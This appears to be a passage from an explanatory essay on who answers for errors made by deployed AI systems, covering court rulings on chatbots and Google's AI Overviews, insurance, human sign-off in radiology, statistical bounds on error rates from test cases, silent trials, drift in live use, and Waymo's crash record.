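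DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German decisions suggest that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites tell customers. That seems plausible, although one decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and the other is open to appeal. In both cases the company was talking to customers about its own business. The refunds office would be in much the same position if its system wrongly told a customer that the policy didn't allow a refund.

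### Google's AI Overviews in the German courts

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system summarises what other people have written. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its ordinary search results, are an example. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publishing business. Users who searched for this combination got an overview saying that the business was known for dubious practices. The system had mixed it up with unrelated companies. LG München I found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and that the article listed as the first source didn't mention the publishers.

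German courts had long treated search engines as indirect participants in other people's unlawful statements, required to act only once someone pointed out an obvious violation. On May 28, 2026, the Munich court held Google directly responsible. It reasoned that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had weighed the sources and composed a new answer in its own words, and only Google could influence the algorithms that did so. The court didn't have to find Google at fault, because causing the harm is enough for this type of claim.

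Google argued that sensible users know they should check AI overviews against the links. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement isn't normally excused because others could have checked it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The same reasoning would count against any deployer that tells customers to verify its AI's output while advertising how much time the AI saves them.

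The court also worried that nobody would answer for some errors. The publishers couldn't sue the websites that Google had linked, because those sites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victims of a false statement that took investigation to disprove would have nobody to sue.

The ruling settles less than its publicity suggested. It is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. In June, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same answer and cites related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as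 the operator's own commercial statements. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court thought users understood them as summaries of other websites. Both results could stand, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition and the Munich case concerned a company's reputation.

A court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court on September 24, 2026. Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the doctor complained the day a colleague spotted the error, but Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The court remarked that Google could have found the mistake by asking its own AI about the doctor's objections. The case suggests that a deployer needs someone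 who can receive complaints, investigate them and correct the system, even if nobody reviews the outputs beforehand.

### How insurers treat AI errors

A deployer that expects to be liable can try to insure itself, but some insurers have moved to exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025), the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude such liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. An office that assumes its existing policy covers the refunds system should read the wording at its next renewal.

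Insurers worry about correlated errors for the same reason the refunds office should. Insurers can spread the cost of unrelated mistakes across many customers, but not if a fault in one widely used model causes thousands of companies to claim in the same week.

Other insurers sell dedicated cover. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and the company whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot has malpractice insurance for it. The Financial Times article *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a policy that the start-up Armilla developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when an AI system performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single bad answer like the one from Air Canada's chatbot wouldn't trigger a payment.

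With that kind of policy, the refunds office could insure against its error rate rising from 2% to 6%, but it would still have to pay for the 200 errors a month it already expects. If nobody had measured the error rate, the insurer would have no baseline and might charge more, limit the cover or refuse it. Insurance therefore can't replace measurement, though some deployers may test their systems because an insurer requires it before selling a policy.

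### Chest X-rays that only a person may sign

British radiology shows how accountability can keep human review in place however accurate the AI is. Hospitals take more chest X-rays than any other kind of scan, and many are normal. The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal for an AI to report the normal X-rays by itself and leave the rest to radiologists.

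UK law currently prohibits AI systems from reporting medical scans autonomously. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, require identified people to take responsibility for each scan and a human operator to be the final signatory of the report. Some AI systems detect more than 99% of abnormal scans in studies, but the regulations require a human signature regardless of the system's error rate.

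The rule has a medical reason as well as a formal one. The regulations define a report as a clinical evaluation, which includes what the scan means for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who might need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. An AI that sees only the image could describe it correctly and still give the doctor the wrong impression. Specialists also do not agree on what "normal" means for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, or for someone who has just had surgery. Until they do, a hospital and its supplier could disagree about whether the AI had made an error.

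Changing the regulations would not settle who answers for a missed cancer. Suppliers' instructions typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional saw the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, and others the hospital trust that deployed the system. Nash and colleagues found no established framework for deciding between them, and expect court cases to settle part of the question. That would put the first injured patients through years of litigation. In a joint statement, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the Royal College of Radiologists and two other professional bodies ask regulators to make clear who is responsible.

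Nash and colleagues argue that patients would need a way to opt out of fully automated reports under Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the UK rules for many automated decisions, but keeps stricter conditions for those that use sensitive information such as health data. With fully automated reporting, hospitals would also lose their usual way of finding mistakes, which is to compare one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI called normal, because hospitals and patients report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

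One possible way round the regulations is to let the AI write the report and have a radiologist sign it. Oxipit (2025), a company that sells an autonomous system with European safety approval, wrote after a UK conference panel that concerns about IR(ME)R seemed to fade if a radiologist could sign off the automatic report and the hospital had robust quality checks. The value of that signature depends on what the radiologist does before signing. A radiologist who opens each scan does much the same job as before and saves mainly typing, while one who signs a list of 100 reports without looking at the scans meets the rule only formally. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists states that radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they used AI, so whoever signed the list would answer for a cancer they never had a real chance to see. The radiologist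 would then be a moral crumple zone, to the benefit of both the hospital and the supplier.

### When a signature makes an error owned

A person who signs off on an AI system's decision is responsible for an error in it if they could have prevented that error. To do so, they need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing the queue. Authority alone isn't enough, since the officers who used HART in Durham had the final say but frequently followed its score anyway. A deployer can test the sign-off by asking which decisions would change without it and by planting errors among the cases. If almost no decisions would change and the planted errors get through, the sign-off mainly determines who gets blamed.

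Even a conscientious reviewer can't be held responsible for every error they approve. The refunds reviewer may deserve criticism for a particular miss, such as a receipt with the wrong name on it. But a manager who knows that the AI is wrong 5% of the time and that review catches 60% of its errors has chosen an arrangement that will let through about 200 errors a month, and shouldn't treat each one as a surprise or the reviewer's personal failing. The office should answer for those errors as a group. If it disciplines reviewers for all of them, they will probably protect themselves by overriding more correct decisions, and each extra percentage point on the false override rate would cost the office another $38,000 a month.

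Even when a reviewer signs off on a case without really checking it, the signature gives the customer or patient a name to write to. A deployer can provide a name more honestly by choosing someone who answers for the system as a whole. In the refunds office, this could be a manager who sees the audit results, handles complaints, has a budget for compensation and can switch the system off. The manager would be responsible for errors even in cases that no person had seen.

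At an error rate of 2%, letting the AI act alone also costs the office $41,200 a month less than reviewing every case. That money could pay for the manager, the audits and an appeals process that finds and compensates wrongly refused customers. The office can do this only if it knows the error rate is close to 2%. The manager can hardly set a compensation budget or agree to answer for the system without a measurement of that rate.

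## Measuring an error rate from test cases

The manager responsible for the refunds system needs an estimate of its error rate and some idea of how wrong that estimate could be. Testing the system on a few hundred real requests can provide both. A spreadsheet can do the statistics, so most of the work is choosing the requests and finding out what the right decisions were.

### Running the test

The office should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the AI's answers. For example, it has to decide whether paying $85 on a valid $80 claim counts. The definition can change the measured error rate a great deal. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its answers matched human review on 62% of 884 notes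 for the severity of side effects, and on 87% for whether the doctor attributed them to the treatment. Its error rate on the same notes was therefore 38% for severity and 13% for attribution.

Someone then has to establish the right answer for each case without seeing what the AI decided. Asking people to confirm or correct the AI's decisions makes the AI look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with an AI's suggestions and some without. People who saw the suggestions largely adopted them, and felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers used those labels as the answer key, the same AI's measured performance rose significantly. The effect should be smaller in the refunds office, because applying a refund policy takes less judgement than choosing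 a theme. Still, a clerk who reads "refuse, outside the 30-day window" may not look up the delivery date.

A second AI is a poor substitute for a human checker. In a test of AI code review, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) used another model to recheck 40 verdicts, and the second model agreed with all of them. The paper does not count this as verification, because the two models could share the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much errors overlap between image-recognition networks. Even between the most dissimilar networks, the correlation of errors was close to 0.6, compared with zero for unrelated errors.

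The office should draw the cases at random from all the work the AI would do. It could number every request that arrives in a month and have a computer pick 250. Complaints and typical examples are unsuitable because nobody knows how either differs from the rest of the work.

A shadow test lets the office use current requests without risk to customers. The AI decides each request as it arrives, but the office only records the decision. Staff handle the request as before and never see the AI's answer. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, specifies that the AI must work on live data and stay unchanged during the trial. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review also found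 that methods varied hugely and that clear guidelines were lacking. A supplier who mentions a silent trial should therefore expect questions about how it chose the cases and who supplied the correct answers.

Shadow tests can expose faults that tests on stored cases miss, because live data arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected order. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for robotic agents in isolation and then in shadow. On average, the shadow stage exposed 17 more cases per run in which an upgrade drifted from policy, and 8 more in which it retried actions unstably. But a shadow test won't show whether fraudsters would learn to exploit the AI, because customers never receive its decisions and so can't react to them.

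At the end of the month, two experienced clerks separately investigate the 250 requests, using warehouse scans and bank records that may not have existed at the time. If that costs $40 a case, the test costs $10,000, a fifth of what the office pays for a month of full review. The office then counts the AI's errors.

### Turning the count into an upper bound

Suppose the AI makes no errors in *n* cases. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the AI gets any one of them right with probability 1 − *p* and all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, a clean run of 250 cases would happen about three times in a million. At 1% it would happen about 8% of the time, so 1% is still plausible. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time:

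(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For 250 cases this gives 1.2%, compared with an exact answer of 1.19%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

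The equation also gives the number of test cases the refunds office needs. If the system makes no errors, 80 cases are enough to put the upper bound below the office's break-even rate of 3.7%. For stricter limits, Srivastava gives 299 error-free cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Counting cases soon becomes impractical for much rarer harms.

Most tests produce some errors. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for that situation in 1934. It uses the same reasoning, except that the office now looks for the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur just 5% of the time:

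Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* cases are wrong. When *k* is zero, only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*) solves the equation.

| Errors in 250 cases | Estimated error rate | 95% upper bound | Is the bound below the 3.7% break-even rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
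| 0 | 0% | 1.2% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 6 | 2.4% | 4.7% | No |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. If the true rate is above some limit, the method will put the bound below that limit in at most 5% of tests. This doesn't mean that this particular AI has a 95% chance of being under 4.7%, because that chance would depend on what the office believed beforehand. Published bounds can differ because some writers report a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Srivastava's worked example of an invented refund agent uses a two-sided interval and gives an upper limit of 6.0% for no failures in 60 trials, whereas the one-sided method used here gives 4.9%.

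### Deciding what to do after six errors

With six errors, the AI's estimated error rate at the refunds office is 2.4%. This is below the break-even rate, so on that figure the AI should act alone, but the upper bound of 4.7% is above it. If the true rate is 2.4%, reviewing every case wastes about $31,000 a month. If it is 4.7%, letting the AI act alone costs roughly $25,000 a month more than review would. Statisticians disagree about which rule to use in this situation, and the rules lead to different decisions here.

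One approach is to minimise expected cost. The refunds office starts with a prior, which is its belief about the error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose it expected an error rate of about 5% and gave that guess the weight of 20 earlier cases, one of them wrong. Adding the test's 6 errors in 250 cases makes 7 in 270, or 2.6%. The office needs only this average because its costs rise in a straight line with the error rate. On this approach, the AI should act alone, which saves about $27,000 a month in expectation. There is still a 13% chance that the true error rate is above break-even.

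*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) defends this approach against the practice of using an upper bound as the estimate in a decision. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, had tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The 3/*n* rule put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that figure as a cautious estimate gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The supposedly cautious figure had made a dangerous disorder look less likely, and the paper concludes that it is better to be candid than conservative.

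But the answer depends on the prior. If the office had expected a 10% error rate and given that guess the weight of 100 cases, its updated average would be 4.6% and it would keep the reviewer. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to express ignorance can give very different results when a test finds no errors. A supplier and a consumer group would probably choose different priors, and both might be sincere.

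The upper-bound rule avoids that argument. Srivastava requires the deployer to set the highest tolerable error rate before the test, and accepts the system only if the upper bound is no higher than that rate. The refunds office's system fails with an upper bound of 4.7%, so the office keeps its reviewer. A regulator could defend the rule on the grounds that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the safeguard, and that a deployer can't pass by stating an optimistic prior. The rule makes most sense when the existing arrangement works well and the people a mistake would harm have no say in the decision.

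Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects to rules of this kind in medicine because they limit the chance of one type of mistake to 5% and allow a much higher chance of the opposite mistake, regardless of how much harm each would do. In the refunds office, an AI with a true error rate of 2.4% would make 6 errors in a typical test of 250 cases and fail. The office would then keep wasting $31,000 a month to guard against a smaller loss.

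Manski prefers to limit regret, the amount by which a choice turns out worse than the best one available. For each possible pass mark, the office takes every error rate that might be true and multiplies the chance that the test leads it to the wrong choice by the monthly cost of that choice. The largest result is that pass mark's worst expected regret, and the office picks the pass mark for which it is smallest. With 250 cases, the best pass mark is 8 errors, which has a worst expected regret of about $6,000 a month, compared with about $23,000 for the upper-bound rule's pass mark of 4 errors.

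| Rule | Most errors in 250 at which the AI may act alone | Decision after 6 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, with the 5% prior | 8 | Act alone |
| Upper bound below break-even | 4 | Keep the reviewer |
| Least regret | 8 | Act alone |

The rules therefore disagree only if the test finds between 5 and 8 errors. Comparing the observed rate with break-even would allow 9 errors. This fits Manski's account of clinical trials, where the least-regret rule usually comes close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also finds least regret less conservative than tests at the usual 1% or 5% levels. The approach can also justify smaller tests. A melanoma trial that Manski re-examined enrolled 1,939 patients to meet the usual standards, but 488 would have kept the expected loss from a wrong choice within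 the level its investigators had accepted.

For the refunds office, least regret seems the better rule. The $400 already includes what wrong decisions cost customers, and the office can correct many wrongful refusals later. The case for the upper bound is stronger where a mistake is permanent or where the deployer profits from errors that harm others. Under either rule, the office still needs its limits on payments in case of a faulty update.

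It could also test more cases. If the AI made 15 errors in 625 cases, the estimate would still be 2.4%, but the upper bound would fall to just below 3.7% and all three rules would give the same result.

### What breaks the arithmetic

**Related cases.** The formulas treat every case as independent. Suppose the 250 requests cover 50 products, with five requests for each, and an AI that misreads a product's return terms in one request tends to get the others for that product wrong too. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* is 0.5, the 250 cases provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. The six errors count as about two, and the upper bound rises from 4.7% to 7.4%.

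Correcting for clustered test cases can overturn a finding. The full title of *We Fixed the Scorer First* ends with "Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result". Lijo found 140 clean briefs in an experiment and calculated an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate, but called the calculation generous because the briefs came from only 20 packets of source documents. If each packet counted as a single case, the bound would be about 14%.

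**Groups with worse rates.** Suppose 25 of the 250 requests came from abroad and accounted for 4 of the 6 errors. The estimated error rate would be 16% for requests from abroad and under 1% for the rest. With only 25 cases, the true rate for that group could be as high as a third. The office can draw extra cases from a small group it is worried about, provided it weights them by their true share when calculating the overall rate. It should choose the groups before looking at the errors, because almost any six errors will seem to have something in common.

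**Experts who disagree.** In Gallifant and colleagues' study, research staff working without the AI agreed poorly about side effects, scoring between 0.22 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With the AI's help they scored between 0.82 and 0.85. They also became more accurate, but people who all see the same suggestion will agree more even when it is wrong. If the refunds office's two clerks can't agree on 5 of the 250 cases, and the AI made 6 errors on the rest, the observed rate is anywhere from 2.4% to 4.4%. The break-even rate falls within that range. Testing thousands more cases wouldn't narrow the range, because about 2% of them would also be disputed. To narrow it, the office would have to rewrite the ambiguous part of its policy.

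*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that a decision-maker in this position doesn't have to declare one possibility true. The office can compare the regret of each choice across the whole range of error rates. If the rate is 2.4%, reviewing wastes about $31,000 a month, and if it is 4.4%, letting the AI act alone wastes about $17,000, so letting it act alone is still the smaller risk.

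**Model updates.** A test result applies to the version that was tested. Srivastava proposes recording the model, instructions, tools and data sources behind each result, with rules for what happens when one of them changes. In the worked example, the deployer must repeat the test of the refund limit after a minor model update, and a major update cancels the old result. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images, and only 27% reported the model version. A hospital reading one of the other studies can't tell whether the evidence concerns the product it is about to buy. Only 22% of the 131 studies calculated how many cases they needed.

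Repeated testing makes an AI more likely to pass by luck. An AI whose true error rate is exactly at break-even has about a 4.5% chance of making 4 or fewer errors in 250 cases and passing the upper-bound test. If the office runs a fresh test every month and removes the reviewer at the first pass, that AI has a more than 40% chance of passing within a year. Checking the count every Friday and stopping the test after a good week also raises the chance of a lucky pass, though less obviously. The office should fix the number of cases in advance. If it wants to check the results twice, it can require 97.5% confidence each time. The same requirement applies to the plan to extend the test to 625 cases, unless the office intended to test that many from the start.

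An office that already has a reviewer still needs the test, because how often the reviewer changes the AI's decisions depends on the reviewer as much as on the AI. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the refunds reviewer would change only 6.9% of its decisions. A reviewer who gets tired and approves everything would produce a log that makes the AI look nearly perfect. The people in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment who adopted the suggestions would have produced a similar log.

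A related problem appears once the reviewer has gone. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers teams that release changes to an AI system based on offline tests. If they stop measuring live results for the changes that score well, they can no longer tell whether a good score still predicts a good result. The paper concludes that such teams need randomised audits, which the same two clerks could do for the refunds office.

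### When accuracy falls in live use

Even a well-run test on past cases may not predict live performance. Before their trial on 884 live notes, Gallifant and colleagues tested the same system on 263 stored ones. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses real side effects or reports false ones. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in the stored notes. Over three months of silent use in 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The comparison is rough because the live scores combine several kinds of label, but the researchers also describe a decline, which they attribute to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

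In an older silent trial, a model failed largely because the image file format had changed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues built the model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery, and reported the results in *The silent trial* (2022). They measured it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 on held-back images from its original data. On new patients in late 2020 it scored 0.50, because it classed every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected the new patients' ages, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The original images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. Doctors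 never saw the failed model's predictions, so no child had an operation because of them.

That trial also had related cases, since its 523 kidneys came from 150 patients. The fall was far too large for these relationships to explain, but a hospital that wanted an upper bound on the error rate would have had to allow for them.

Performance can also decline after a system has gone live successfully. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

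| System | AUC in validation | AUC in the first six months | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The fall for the laboratory system is small enough to be due to chance. For the ward and sepsis systems, the predicted risks became less accurate sooner, while the systems still ranked patients almost as well as before. This matters when staff act on any risk above a fixed threshold. The loss of accuracy was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. The study is observational and covers one organisation. Staff were also acting on the predictions, so some apparent errors may have arisen because a warning helped the patient.

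Live results aren't always worse than test results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow test of a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 the model listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, while officials allocated rental assistance as usual. Over the next year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the roughly 20% that earlier tests had suggested. But 100 people are too few to reliably detect a moderate decline.

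Results from other sites are an even weaker guide. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, an earlier system that hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that hospitals can't simply adopt a threshold that worked at another site, and that testing before launch can't replace monitoring afterwards.

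Monitoring is also delayed because the right answers arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcomes that would show whether the laboratory system's predictions were correct took up to eight weeks to appear, but missing and late data were visible at once. The refunds office can likewise count each day how many requests reach the AI without a delivery record, and send those requests to a person until the records are back.

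## Judging safety when serious harm is rare

The refunds office can learn a lot from 250 test cases because its AI's errors are fairly common and cost $400 each. Driverless cars are harder to judge because deaths are rare. About one person dies for every 92 million miles Americans drive. A car that was ten times as dangerous as the average driver and covered 50,000 miles a year would still average about 180 years between deaths.

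### Why testing alone isn't enough

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

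They also examined a common shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug they find, plot how fast the failure rate is falling and extend the line to predict future rates. In one experiment, the program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on under 0.1% after a handful of fixes. On that trend, it would need 23 fixes to be safe enough for flight, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

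Systems that receive inputs slowly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. The refunds system is one of these, since it could process a year of old requests in far less than a year. But someone still has to determine the right answer to each request, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than running the program.

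Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running without failure for the next thousand, but only about one chance in a million of doing so for the next billion. Stronger claims require other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the evidence then available was strong enough. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

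### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Rearranging the 3/*n* rule gives the distance as 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

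The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death raises it to about 435 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require a developer to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

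Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars couldn't prove them safe by test-driving them before release. They noted that injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so a fleet could in principle show that its rate of both is low within a few million miles. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has since driven far enough to do so.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

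Waymo (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. They had also been in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The June update raised the total to 271 million miles and the reduction in crashes causing serious or fatal injury to 95%.

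Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers depends on how it estimates the human crash rate. It uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes, it weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

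The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

The 95% reduction is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes by June, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark. The difference is still statistically significant, because the upper bound for a count of three is about 7.8, which is 87% below the benchmark.

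The results are less certain for single cities and some types of crash. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta by March, but average drivers would have had only 1.2 over that distance, and none about 30% of the time. Atlanta's reductions in airbag and injury crashes were statistically significant. Across all cities, injury crashes fell significantly in every category Waymo lists, but airbag crashes didn't fall significantly for head-on collisions, where Waymo had 9 against an expected 13.

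### Criticisms of the comparison

Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report its crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, has now done its own analysis of Waymo's crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Over 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (95% range 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the mileage data still came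 from Waymo.

The IIHS study also shows how much a benchmark can vary. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.7 injury crashes per million miles. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found 1.3, because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas and didn't correct for unreported crashes. We can test whether Waymo's result depends on its high benchmark by comparing its injury crash rate across all cities, 0.67, with the IIHS study's overall human rate, 1.49. The periods don't match, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, so we can be more confident that there is a benefit than that we know its size.

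San Francisco also had one of the smallest reductions in police-reportable crashes that the IIHS found, at 35%. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain this. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

Critics also object that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo responds that it compares them with people driving in the same areas. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be on freeways or in snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

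Many of Waymo's cars are empty, so fewer people are at risk. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference. Empty miles could still add to traffic, but at Waymo's injury rate, injuries would rise only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving.

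Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in an unusual situation. The company says this has always been part of the design and that an outside audit confirmed the cars count as autonomous. Whether or not they do, their crash rate reflects the cars and the remote staff working together. A company that used the same software without the staff couldn't assume the same rate.

Recalls reveal faults that a crash rate can hide. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed. The usual error bars on a crash rate are calculated as if crashes were independent, but these two had the same cause. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything doesn't appear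 in crash statistics. Waymo said that neither fault had injured anyone, and it could correct the whole fleet with an update.

Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo doesn't claim that it does; it decides whether a new version is safe enough in a separate review before release, then uses the crash record to check those decisions.

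### What the record can tell us about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result. The IIHS figures support that. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but average drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

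By June 2026 the same rate would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo has had about three serious crashes, including any fatal ones, so at most about three were fatal. Average drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The deaths alone are therefore not yet enough to conclude that Waymo is safer, though they give no reason to think it is more dangerous.

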